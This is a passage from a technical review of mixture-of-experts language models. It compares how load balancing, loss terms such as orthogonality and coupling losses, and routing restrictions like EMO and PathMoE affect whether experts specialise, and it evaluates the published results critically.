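Across 98 training configurations, weaker load balancing raised purity but left more experts underused. The severity of this trade-off depended mainly on how much text the balancing covered at once. Each training sequence had 8,192 tokens in a single language, so balancing within one sequence pushes Thai tokens, for example, towards all 32 experts. Balancing over 64 sequences lets Thai use a few experts while other languages use the rest, and models trained this way achieved both high purity and high utilisation. Limiting the number of tokens per expert and skipping any excess also reduced specialisation,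 so measures against collapse can prevent the specialisation they are meant to protect.

Purity gives every expert equal weight, so an expert that receives ten tokens, all from one Thai article, scores a perfect 1. This could inflate the scores of models with many underused experts, though not those of the models with high utilisation. A classifier could also identify the language-specific tokens without context, so a router could score well just by sorting the vocabulary. High purity shows that languages use different experts, but not that four experts could process Thai without the others.

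In an eight-layer version, the first MoE layer separated the languages poorly, but the last separated them better than any single-layer model had. Bandarkar and colleagues, by contrast, found that large language models used different experts for different languages in both their first and last layers.

Falke and colleagues also trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of ordinary training text. Balancing over more sequences lowered the loss while utilisation stayed at about 0.96, and the gains were largest on specialised material such as mathematics. They plausibly attribute these gains to greater specialisation, but they could not measure purity in these models because ordinary text has no reference division.

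### Competition without a separate router

Rossigneux and Haroun made modules compete inside an image classifier, with no router and no known division. In their main experiments, they split a layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, the network keeps the module with the strongest activity on and sets the others to zero.

A softmax turns the strengths of the modules' activity into probabilities $q(x)$, and an extra loss shapes these probabilities:

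$$L_{\text{route}} = \underset{x}{\text{mean}}\; H\big(q(x)\big) \;-\; H\Big(\underset{x}{\text{mean}}\; q(x)\Big).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is 0 if one module has all the probability and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if four modules share it equally. The loss therefore favours a clear choice for each image and even use overall:

| Behaviour | Entropy for each image | Entropy of average use | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
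| Clear choices, with all modules used evenly | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| The same module for every image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No clear choice for any image | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

Collapse and indecision get the same poor score. The loss does not use the images' class labels, although the classifier's main loss does.

One study trained networks on 100 classes of photographs and measured how much information about an image's class could be gained from knowing which module was most active. With four modules, the highest possible value is 1.39 nats.

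| Network | Accuracy | Information about class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Weights concentrated within modules | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Sparse competition | 57.8% | 0.65 |

The second row shows a direct test of structural modularity. A penalty concentrated the weights within four groups of neurons, but activity in those groups carried hardly any more information about the class than it did in an ordinary network. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's result and extends it to a larger network and a more natural task.

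Rossigneux and Haroun also tried a conventional learned router, with one active module per image and a load-balancing loss. With four modules, it reached a specialisation score of 0.50 at almost the same accuracy as their method, so ordinary mixture-of-experts training produced most of the specialisation at this scale. Their method had a clearer advantage with 16 modules, reaching 56.8% accuracy compared with 51.0% for the learned router.

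Making modules compete for neurons also helped them specialise. When training could widen one module only by narrowing others, the information about class rose from 0.41 to 0.64 with four modules. This fits the idea that scarcity encourages specialisation, although the change also replaced the sharp boundaries between modules with gradual ones.

The modules grouped related classes, such as dogs or vehicles. Classes from the same broad category shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. The groupings were partly consistent between training runs. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in a four-module network, 28% also shared one in a separately trained eight-module network, compared with 14% by chance. If each of four equal modules split neatly in half, about 48% of the pairs would stay together.

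Specialised activity did not guarantee that a module could work alone. In a control experiment, all modules stayed active during training while the extra loss still encouraged clear choices. Which module was strongest again gave some information about the class, but the network performed poorly when only that module ran. Modules could work alone only if they had trained without the others' help.

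Removing modules gives mixed evidence that they specialise. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module it used most, then removed one module at a time. In the second of the three hidden layers after the image-processing stage, this cut accuracy by 22.4 percentage points on the classes assigned to the removed module and by 11.4 points on the rest, a gap of 11.0. But the same test on an ordinary network, divided into arbitrary blocks of neurons, gave a gap of 10.6. Removing the block that responds most strongly to a class is likely to harm that class most, even if nobody trained the blocks to specialise. In the third hidden layer, the gap was 18.2 points with sparse competition and 6.8 without it, which is better evidence that the modules specialise.

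The method gave similar results for class information in two standard image architectures, ResNet-18 and ViT-Tiny, which suggests that it does not depend on a particular architecture. But Rossigneux and Haroun routed at most three layers, so they leave open whether modules in successive layers would form pathways.

### Architecture without further pressure

Three of these experiments come close to testing division alone: the blended modules of Mittal and colleagues, Béna and Goodman's moderately separated modules, and the image classifier with concentrated weights. In all three, specialisation was weak or far from complete. Running one module at a time is not enough to fix this, since Rosenbaum and colleagues' routers did that and often collapsed.

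Modules specialised more when one module could not do everything and several modules could not easily share the same input. In the vowel experiment, each expert was too simple to handle all the vowels, and the competitive error discouraged sharing. Falke and colleagues set these limits by using load balancing and allowing only four experts per token.

Most MoE language models also use top-k selection and load balancing, which Cook and colleagues' baseline network lacked. Its modules' failure to specialise, like other cases where dividing a network was not enough, is therefore weak evidence that these models also need a routing cost like the one in the Mixture-of-Pathways model.

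## Load balancing and losses that shape expert roles

In a language test, Falke and colleagues showed that load balancing can stop experts from specialising, depending on how much text the balancing covers at once.

### Two experts and two documents

Suppose a router with two experts processes two equally long documents, one about mathematics and one about law. It sends every mathematics token to expert 1 and every law token to expert 2, with near certainty. The load-balancing loss multiplies each expert's share of the batch's tokens by its average routing probability, adds the products, and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. If each batch holds one document, the loss is 2 × (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 2 for the mathematics batch and the same for the law batch. If one batch holds both documents, each expert gets half the tokens, and the loss is 2 × (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = 1, the minimum it is meant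 to reach.

| Routing | One document per batch | Both documents in one batch |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per document | 2 | 1 |
| Each document split evenly | 1 | 1 |
| Everything to expert 1 | 2 | 2 |

When each batch contains only one document, the load-balancing loss penalises a router that sends each subject to its own expert as heavily as one that sends everything to a single expert. The router can lower the penalty only by splitting each document between the two experts, so both train on both subjects.

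### Balancing over more text

Real training often resembles the one-document case. Developers spread training over many processors, and each group of processors handles a "micro-batch" of a few sequences. The "global batch" is all the text the model processes between weight updates. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that most open-source training software computed the penalty separately for each micro-batch and then averaged the results. A micro-batch often contains text from a single domain.

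Their remedy changes one term. For $G$ micro-batches, let $f_i^j$ be expert $i$'s share of the tokens in micro-batch $j$, $P_i^j$ its average routing probability there, and $\bar f_i$ its share of the global batch. The two penalties are

$$L_{\text{micro}} = \frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i^j P_i^j, \qquad L_{\text{global}} = \frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i\, P_i^j .$$

In the two-document case, both $\bar f_i$ equal ½. The mathematics batch then scores 2 × (½$P_1$ + ½$P_2$), which is 1 whatever the probabilities are, so the penalty no longer pushes the router to split the document. The processors only need to exchange one number per expert. If there are too few processors to handle the global batch at once, a running count over successive micro-batches approximates the global count.

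Qiu and colleagues trained models of three sizes with both kinds of balancing. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Parameters (total / active) | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4B / 0.6B | 120B | 4 → 512 | 8.17 → 8.04 | 41.6% → 43.5% | 13.6% → 15.3% |
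| 3.4B / 0.6B | 400B | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 49.0% → 49.8% | 21.3% → 25.4% |
| 15B / 2.5B | 400B | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 60.0% → 60.8% | 48.1% → 54.3% |
| 43B / 6.6B | 120B | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 55.0% → 57.3% | 42.1% → 46.3% |

A larger batch helped mainly because its text was more varied, rather than because more tokens gave a less noisy estimate of expert use. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the experts' shares from a random sample of tokens from the global batch, no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity in the first setting was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 with the full global batch. Weakening the micro-batch penalty to an eighth of its usual strength lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.159.

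The timing of global balancing also mattered. A small model that switched from narrow to global balancing a tenth of the way through training gained only about half as much as it would have with global balancing throughout. Switching from global to narrow balancing at the halfway point lost nearly all of the advantage. This fits the finding that many of OLMoE's routing choices had settled after 1% of training.

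Expert use also varied by domain. With micro-batch balancing, experts had similar loads on English literature, and none handled more than 15% of the tokens from code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts each handled more than 20% of the mathematics tokens, at least three times an even share. Chinese legal, literary and general texts relied on many of the same experts, with hardly any overlap with those used for code. For general English text, few experts were heavily used.

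Qiu and colleagues suggest that narrow balancing partly explains why models such as Mixtral showed no clear experts for subjects. Another possible explanation is that Mixtral's experts began as identical copies, and both could be true. Qiu and colleagues judged specialisation only by how often the router selected each expert, so their results show that the router selects different experts for different domains, but not that those experts compute different things.

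Balancing load within each micro-batch is still used partly because it helps keep all the processors busy. If a micro-batch is all mathematics and the mathematics experts are on one processor, the other processors sit idle. Global balancing slowed training of the largest model by 5.8%. Adding a micro-batch penalty at 1% of the strength of the global penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6%, with little loss of quality.

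"Global" balancing can also mean several things. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the amount of text over which balance is computed as part of the training objective. It distinguishes five versions, and people often call three of them global. *$\phi$-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) aims to balance expert use over the entire data distribution, because balancing over small batches distorts routing. The choice matters most when other constraints concentrate routing. Wang and colleagues limited each document in EMO to a pool of experts and found that micro-batch balancing made training unstable.

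### Balancing without a penalty

Some models replace the penalty with a bias for each expert, so the router receives no gradient from a balancing loss. This method is known as loss-free balancing. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that the router adds the bias to the expert's score before top-k selection. After each batch, the training program raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones.

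*Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use this method, while Qwen3 uses a global penalty. It argues that both approaches allow experts to specialise. But using a bias does not remove the problem of narrow batches. When Qiu and colleagues updated the biases using counts from 4 sequences, their small model reached a perplexity of 8.52, compared with 8.08 when the counts came from 512 sequences.

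Both methods can also fail to balance the load. Microsoft Research's *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that uses one of 96 experts per token. In its lowest layer, the usual penalty came close to its minimum while some experts received almost no tokens and the busiest received nearly three times an even share. This can happen because the penalty equals 1 whenever all the average probabilities $P_i$ are equal, whatever the token shares are. If one expert's probability is slightly higher than the others' on every token, it receives all the tokens even though the probabilities are almost uniform.

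Loss-free balancing did worse in this model. The biases in the lower layers grew until they outweighed the router's scores, and one expert received almost half of all tokens. The developers solved the problem by using more experts per token in the lowest eight layers for the first 90% of training. They also tried a stricter balancing penalty, but it lowered MMLU accuracy.

### Directions that every token shares

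Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a geometric account of what the penalty does to a router. They write each token's hidden state as

$$h_t = \mu + \xi_t,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all the tokens and the individual parts $\xi_t$ average to zero. They replace the usual penalty with a simpler one, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and an even split. If $W$ is the router's weight matrix, then $a = W\mu$ is the list of scores that the common part adds to the experts.

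When scores are small, the softmax is almost linear, so the contributions of the individual parts cancel in the average. The penalty for $N$ experts becomes approximately

$$L \approx \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (a_i - \bar a)^2,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the $a_i$. Suppose the common part adds 0.3 to expert 1's score and −0.1 to expert 2's. Expert 1's average probability is then about 60%. The penalty disappears only when both additions are equal, and adding the same amount to every score changes neither the softmax nor the top-k choice. The router has then learned to ignore $\mu$.

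In a batch that contains only mathematics, every token shares the feature "mathematics", so it is part of $\mu$, and the penalty trains the router to disregard it. In a mixed batch, the same feature distinguishes some tokens from others, so it is part of $\xi_t$ and the router can use it. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick propose their result as a possible explanation of Qiu and colleagues' findings. They add that the common direction changes from one small batch to the next, which makes it harder for the router to find informative directions.

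The proof applies to a router trained only to balance its load. In practice the language-modelling loss trains the router too, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect the router to weaken shared directions but not ignore them completely.

They looked for this effect in finished models. In gpt-oss-20b, trained with the penalty, the hidden states of tokens within a passage became more alike in later layers, but the router's scores did not after layer 11. The router's weights responded only weakly to the strongest direction the hidden states shared. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, also trained with the penalty, showed similar suppression. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which use loss-free balancing, did not.

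However, the two pairs of models also differ in their optimiser, which was AdamW for the first pair and Muon for the second. In Trinity Mini, hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less to suppress. Moonlight and DeepSeek-V2-Lite are a closer comparison because they share an architecture, but their optimisers still differ. Training one architecture with each optimiser, with and without the penalty, would separate the two explanations.

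Loss-free balancing might also cause less suppression, because a bias can cancel the extra score that a constant shared direction gives an expert, so the router's weights need not change. But the bias adjusts too slowly to keep up with a direction that changes with every batch.

### Making experts' outputs differ

Balancing over a larger batch doesn't help when all the training text is about one subject. This often happens in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* that balancing then starts a feedback loop. It sends tokens to poorly matched experts, which learn from similar data and become alike. As the experts become harder to tell apart, the router's choices become even more uniform.

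They add two losses to break the loop. The first, the orthogonality loss, compares the outputs of experts that process the same token. If $o_{tj}$ is expert $j$'s output for token $t$, the loss is

$$L_o = \sum_t \sum_{j \neq k} \left\lVert \frac{\langle o_{tj}, o_{tk}\rangle}{\langle o_{tk}, o_{tk}\rangle + \epsilon}\, o_{tk} \right\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each term is the squared length of the part of one output that points along another. For the outputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the two terms are 0.5 and 1. For perpendicular outputs, both are zero. Because the terms depend on length as well as angle, experts can also lower the loss by producing smaller outputs. Halving every output cuts the loss to a quarter without making the experts any more different.

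The second, the variance loss, rewards routing weights that vary between tokens. If $s_{tj}$ is expert $j$'s weight for token $t$ and $\bar s_j$ its average over the batch, then for $n$ experts

$$L_v = -\frac1n \sum_t\sum_j (s_{tj}-\bar s_j)^2 .$$

With two tokens and two experts, the loss is 0 if each token gives both experts a weight of ½, and also if both tokens go to expert 1. It reaches its minimum of −0.5 when each token goes entirely to a different expert. The loss therefore discourages both splitting tokens evenly and sending them all to one expert, but its value is the same whichever token goes to which expert.

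Guo and colleagues fine-tuned three existing models of about 16 billion parameters on 6,000 examples per benchmark. Their method had the highest average score in 29 of 33 comparisons with four other balancing methods. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 50.9% with their method and 44.8% with the ordinary penalty. Overlap between experts fell by up to 45%, and the variance of routing weights rose by more than 150%, while the load stayed about as balanced as before.

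The lower overlap and higher variance mainly confirm that training minimised the losses, which target nearly the same quantities. The benchmark gains are more independent evidence, but they have several possible causes. Removing the balancing penalty without adding anything also improved the scores, so part of the benefit may come from offsetting the harm that penalty does.

### Activations and links between layers

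Hu and colleagues also penalise similarity between experts that process the same token, but they measure it inside the experts. An expert first computes a list of neuron activations $z$, then multiplies it by a final matrix to produce its output. For the set $A_l$ of experts active in layer $l$, the intra-layer loss for one token is

$$R_{\text{sp}} = \sum_l \sum_{e \neq v \in A_l} \cos^2\!\big(z^{(l,e)}, z^{(l,v)}\big).$$

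The cosine depends only on the directions of the two lists, and is 1 when they match and 0 when they are perpendicular, so shrinking the activations doesn't lower it. Hu and colleagues prove that, for one token, the cosine between two experts' activations equals the cosine between the gradients of their final matrices, so perpendicular activations give perpendicular updates. This happens because the layer adds up the experts' outputs, so all of them receive the same error signal and only their activations make the gradients differ.

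But experts with perpendicular activations can still compute the same function, because the order of neurons inside an expert is arbitrary. Suppose expert 2 is a copy of expert 1 with its two neurons swapped, along with their weights. If expert 1 has activations (3, 0), expert 2 has (0, 3), so the loss is zero even though their outputs are identical. Guo and colleagues' loss would detect the duplication because it compares outputs.

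The second loss is meant to strengthen the links between layers that Yao and colleagues found forming without any such encouragement. Let $s^{(l,e)}$ be the routing probability of expert $e$ in layer $l$. The cross-layer coupling loss for one token is

$$R_{\text{cp}} = -\sum_{l}\sum_{e}\sum_{v \in T_{l,e}} s^{(l,e)}\, s^{(l+1,v)},$$

where $T_{l,e}$ contains the $k$ experts in the next layer that have the highest joint probability with expert $e$. Hu and colleagues describe this as rewarding stable pairs of experts, but the formula does something simpler. For a fixed $e$, the joint probability is highest for whichever next-layer experts have the highest probabilities themselves, so the set is the same for every $e$. The probabilities in layer $l$ add up to 1, which leaves

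$$R_{\text{cp}} = -\sum_l \sum_{v \in \text{top-}k} s^{(l+1,v)} .$$

If the next layer gives its top expert a probability of 0.7 and $k = 1$, the reward is 0.7 regardless of which expert the previous layer used. As printed, the loss therefore rewards confident routing rather than particular pairs of experts. The paper's proof that the loss is compatible with balanced use reaches the optimum by assigning tokens to the experts in rotation, regardless of what the tokens contain.

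Confident routing could still strengthen the links indirectly, because neighbouring routers receive similar hidden states. Some practical evidence for this comes from Hu and colleagues, who placed experts that often followed each other on the same processor. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained only with load balancing, this did not speed up answering exam questions. With the two new losses, the model ran 7% faster, which suggests that its routes had become more predictable.

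The losses also improved prediction. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on web text, the perplexities were:

| Added to load balancing | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.50 |
| Intra-layer loss | 12.44 |
| Coupling loss | 12.33 |
| Both | 12.27 |
| z-loss | 12.33 |
| Both and z-loss | 12.17 |
| Orthogonality and variance losses | 12.71 |

Repeated runs differed by only about 0.01 to 0.02, so the gains are not noise. Guo and colleagues' losses (last row) made pre-training worse, here and at every other size tested. Hu and colleagues attribute this to routing that becomes too confident too early. However, they describe the variance loss as acting on raw router scores, while Guo and colleagues' formula uses the weights after top-k selection, so the comparison may not be exact. In Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, the orthogonality and variance losses raised DeepSeek-V2-Lite's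 GSM8K score only from 46.2% to 47.0%, while Hu and colleagues' own losses raised it to 50.0%.

### Confident routing and distinct functions

Hu and colleagues interpret better scores and more confident routing (lower routing entropy) as signs of specialisation. They argue that confident routing and specialisation reinforce each other, because when one expert predicts a token better than the others, training shifts routing probability towards that expert, which then learns from a less mixed set of tokens.

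Their proof uses the competitive error of Jacobs and colleagues. Ordinary MoE layers instead blend their experts' outputs, so the proof does not directly apply when several experts run together.

Entropy also cannot distinguish useful specialisation from an arbitrary division. A router that sent words beginning with A to M to one expert and the rest to another could have zero entropy and a balanced load. It would also do well on the main proxy for specialisation used by Hu and colleagues, which is the share of tokens that keep the same top expert between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, and a collapsed router would score 100%. Hu and colleagues' losses raised that share by only one or two percentage points.

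The improvement in perplexity is not specific to the coupling loss either. The z-loss, which discourages large router scores to keep training stable, improved perplexity by as much. Yet it does not specify what experts should compute, and it tends to make routing less confident, while the coupling loss rewards confident routing.

A loss that makes active experts differ can still leave duplicates, because it compares only experts that process the same token. For example, separate experts for closing brackets in Python and in LaTeX may never run together, so neither the orthogonality loss nor the intra-layer loss would discourage the duplication. A more direct check would send one expert's tokens to another and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. If they hardly change, the two experts are interchangeable, even if the router assigns them very different probabilities.

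## Restricting routing so that experts form reusable groups

A loss that makes experts differ does not control which experts the router will use together on a text. In an ordinary MoE, the router picks experts separately for each token, so a document on one narrow subject can use most of the network, and someone who wants to use the model only for mathematics has to load all of it. Several research groups have tried to change this by limiting the router's choices or by training experts for particular roles.

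### A pool of experts for each document

Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject. In EMO, Wang and colleagues therefore route all of a document's tokens within one pool of experts, while different documents can have different pools. The only extra information this requires is where each document begins and ends, so nobody has to label the subjects.

At each MoE layer, the router first computes its usual probability $p_t(i)$ for every token $t$ and expert $i$. The training program averages these over the document's tokens and puts the $d$ experts with the highest averages into the pool $\mathcal{D}$. It then sets the other experts' probabilities to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

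$$\hat p_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{D}.$$

The router sends each token to the $k$ experts with the highest rescaled probabilities and uses those probabilities as the routing weights. The pools do not affect the shared expert.

Suppose a layer has four experts, each token uses one of them, and the pool holds two. A three-token document might have these probabilities:

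| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Token B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Token C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Experts 1 and 2 form the pool. Token C would have gone to expert 3, which is outside the pool. Its probabilities for experts 1 and 2 were 0.10 and 0.30, which become 0.25 and 0.75 after rescaling, so it goes to expert 2 with a weight of 0.75. Without rescaling, expert 2's output would have a weight of only 0.30, and the layer would contribute less to tokens whose top expert is outside the pool.

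Expert 2 now learns from token C, although the router did not rank it first for any token in the document. If similar documents keep getting the same pool, its two experts have to learn everything such documents need, including how to handle punctuation. Like the expert dropout in the Mixture-of-Pathways model, restricting routing to a pool trains a network to work without some of its experts, but a pool excludes the same experts for a whole document.

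The size of the pool during training also matters. Wang and colleagues trained one test model with a pool of 32 for every document. It scored 36.6% on MMLU when it kept 32 experts per layer but 33.6% with all 128, because it had adapted to that one size. They therefore draw the pool size $d$ at random for each document, from 8 (the number of active experts) to 127 (all the routed experts). About one document in five gets a pool of 32 or fewer. With random sizes, the test model scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them. Its score with 8 experts rose from 29.6% to 33.7%.

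Load balancing has to be global, so that it requires even use only across the different pools and not within each document.

### Running a model on a fraction of its experts

Wang and colleagues trained EMO and a standard MoE with the same architecture on a trillion tokens. Each model has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token. To extract the part of a model that serves one domain, such as physics or law, they ran sample questions through the model, ranked each layer's experts by average routing probability, kept the highest-ranked and deleted the rest. This is a stricter test of self-sufficiency than any Cook and colleagues ran on their small networks.

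Over 16 domains of MMLU and 13 of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam, EMO lost about 1 percentage point with 25% of its experts and about 3 points with 12.5%. The standard MoE lost about 10 and 15 points with the same fractions. It scored only 42.4% on MMLU with all its experts, so a loss of 15 points would leave it about 2 points above the 25% expected from guessing. With 8 experts per layer, the standard model answered school mathematics problems with strings of repeated numbers in the published examples, while EMO still wrote coherent sentences, though often with the wrong answer.

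The standard model apparently also used global balancing. Qiu and colleagues found that global balancing makes different domains use more distinct experts, but in this model it did not make any group of experts usable on its own.

A single sample question with a few solved examples was enough to choose a good group of experts. A more elaborate selection method made little difference to EMO, and the standard model still performed poorly with it when few experts remained. The performance of randomly chosen groups soon fell to chance. In a smaller experiment with 130 billion training tokens, a 32-expert subset of EMO did at least as well as a 32-expert MoE trained from scratch.

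The averages exclude the "other" category of both exams, which collects questions that fit no subject. On those questions, the extracted parts did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that each group of experts holds limited capabilities, but it also means that a small part of EMO is a poor substitute for a small general model.

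They describe the full EMO model as matching the standard one, but it scored slightly lower on four of five sets of tests:

| Test | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The models trained on 130 billion tokens differed in the same direction on all five, so the cost is small but probably real.

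### Groups by subject instead of by word type

To see what the groups had in common, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. An AI system then wrote a short description of each cluster. In the standard MoE, the clusters corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, and each document's tokens were scattered across many clusters. In EMO, the clusters corresponded to subjects, such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and books, and most of a document's tokens fell into the same cluster. The first tokens of all the documents formed a separate cluster, presumably because the model has no context at that point. By the second token, the routing usually settled into a pattern that often lasted for the rest of the document.

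The training rule explains why tokens in the same document share experts, but it does not require two separate articles about health to use the same ones. Agreement between documents is therefore more informative. In a larger comparison that supports this result, Wang and colleagues averaged the routing of 20 million web documents within each of 24 subject areas, then compared the areas using cosine similarity. Most pairs of areas scored above 0.6 in the standard model, while EMO's scores were generally below 0.4, especially in later layers. Subject areas that people consider related also had more similar routing.

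Researchers disagree over whether experts specialise in subjects or in narrow linguistic operations. The two models had the same architecture and training text, but one sorted tokens by word type and the other by subject. The kind of specialisation therefore depends on the training constraints, and findings about ordinary MoE models do not show what the architecture can do.

However, Wang and colleagues do not report how a group of experts chosen for one domain performs on another. If the mathematics group answered law questions just as well as the law group, both would be general-purpose cores rather than separate pathways. The low similarity between domains makes this unlikely, but it measures which experts the router selects, not how well those experts would perform on other domains.

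### Adding pools after pretraining

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so it would be useful to make an existing one modular. Wang and colleagues took the standard MoE after its trillion tokens and applied the pools only during annealing, a final phase of 50 billion tokens in which the learning rate falls to zero. These are the MMLU scores without any further training:

| Experts kept per layer | Pools throughout | Pools only in the final phase |
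|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 41.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

The converted model lost 3.5 points with 32 experts and 6.9 with 16, more than twice EMO's loss but far less than the 10 and 15 points that a standard MoE lost. Wang and colleagues say only that the converted model "exhibits signs of modularity", which seems too modest given that the change was made in the last 5% of training. The result is also somewhat surprising, because Qiu and colleagues found that global balancing helps less when it starts late.

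In another trial, the researchers extracted 32 experts from EMO, trained them further and put them back into the full model in place of the originals. The full model improved, but it still performed worse than the extracted part did on its own. This method might eventually make it possible to update one part of a model without retraining the rest, though a single trial is weak evidence for this.

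### A loss that ignores documents

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had pursued the same goal without using document boundaries. Their mutual information loss has the same form as the one Rossigneux and Haroun applied to image classifiers, so it rewards clear choices for each token and even use of the experts overall. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with 32 feed-forward experts in each layer, two of them active, and also used experts for attention. Expert use differed more between domains than under a conventional load-balancing loss.

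To extract part of the model, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 15 billion tokens of Python code while penalising it for using its experts evenly, which deliberately causes a mild form of collapse. Afterwards, about half the experts were active less than 0.3% as often as the most active ones. Deleting the rarely used experts removed 40% to 50% of the parameters without lowering the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. But they compared this only with deleting whole layers, and did not try the same procedure on a standard MoE.

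Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found that it did no better than a standard MoE. Its performance fell considerably when fewer than 40% of the experts remained. They give no figures, so it is hard to judge how closely their version matched the original. Their result does not contradict the HumanEval scores, which also held up only until about half the parameters were removed, but it casts doubt on whether the mutual information loss explains those scores.

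The loss alone may not be enough because a router can fully satisfy it by sorting tokens into types of word, such as prepositions and names. A physics text would still need all the experts, since it contains every type of word. EMO adds a comparison between tokens from the same document, which the loss lacks.

Shen and colleagues had more success adding parts. They froze the model, inserted new experts, and trained only those experts and their router weights on Vietnamese text. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose from 58.4% to 68.0% in Vietnamese but fell from 80.9% to 74.5% in English, because the router sent some English text to the new experts. A penalty on the new router weights reduced the English loss to 2.2 points and the Vietnamese gain to 4.6 points.

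### One router for several layers

EMO restricts which experts can serve a document, but each layer still has its own router. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the route from layer to layer. It defines a path as the sequence of experts that a token's routers rank highest, one per layer. With 16 experts in each of 24 layers, there are $16^{24}$ possible paths (about $10^{29}$), far more than the number of tokens in any training set.

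Their model, PathMoE, uses the same router weights for several layers in a row. With blocks of $B$ layers, the routing probabilities in layer $l$ are

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\lceil l/B \rceil}\, x^{(l)}\big),$$

so for $B = 4$ the first four layers share the matrix $W_1$, the next four share $W_2$, and so on. Each layer keeps its own experts. Neighbouring layers receive similar hidden states, so a shared router tends to give them similar scores. A token that uses expert 3 in one layer will then probably use the expert with that number in the next. The choice can still change when the hidden state does. Forcing all layers in a block to reuse one decision worked less well.

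In a 0.9-billion-parameter model, blocks of four lowered perplexity from 12.91 to 12.29 and raised average accuracy on eight tests from 47.5% to 49.6%. Part of the accuracy gain came from dropping the load-balancing loss, which the standard model kept. PathMoE's advantage was 0.6 points when both models used the loss and 1.6 points when neither did. In a 16-billion-parameter comparison without the loss, PathMoE scored higher on 10 of 12 tests, with an average gain of about 2 points.

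Gu and colleagues also report a routing consistency of about 79%, compared with 48% for the standard model. This measures how similar the sets of active experts are in consecutive layers of one model, not consistency between training runs, which is the criterion for a pathway. Since expert numbers are arbitrary in a standard MoE, they renumbered each layer's experts to match those that most often preceded them, then computed the Jaccard similarity of the sets. With four active experts, 79% means that neighbouring layers typically share about three and a half experts, and 48% means about two and a half. Two random sets would score about 16%, so ordinary training already produces strong links between layers, as Yao and colleagues had found.

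The increase largely results from the design, in which layers in a block share a router. Gu and colleagues argue that block boundaries are not responsible, since the difference remains when they average over stretches of layers that don't match the blocks. But 18 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers lie within a block, so these pairs dominate most such averages. Measuring only the five pairs that cross a boundary would be a better test.

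The claim that tokens gather on a small fraction of the possible paths has a similar problem. A sample of 7.18 million tokens can cover only a tiny fraction of $10^{29}$ paths, however the tokens are routed. In that sample, PathMoE used 5.1 million different paths and the standard model used 6.3 million, so most of the paths used carried only one or two tokens. The busiest paths did have recognisable roles, such as handling punctuation, names, or verbs like "said".

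A training experiment gives better evidence that a network can perform well with few paths. Gu and colleagues trained PathMoE for 5,000 steps, identified its most common paths and allowed only those for the remaining 99% of training. Average accuracy was 46.2% with 10 paths, 48.2% with 100 and 48.9% with 500, compared with 48.7% without a limit. The millions of rare paths evidently contribute little. However, 500 paths can include every expert in the model, so the result does not show that a small group of experts is enough for any task.

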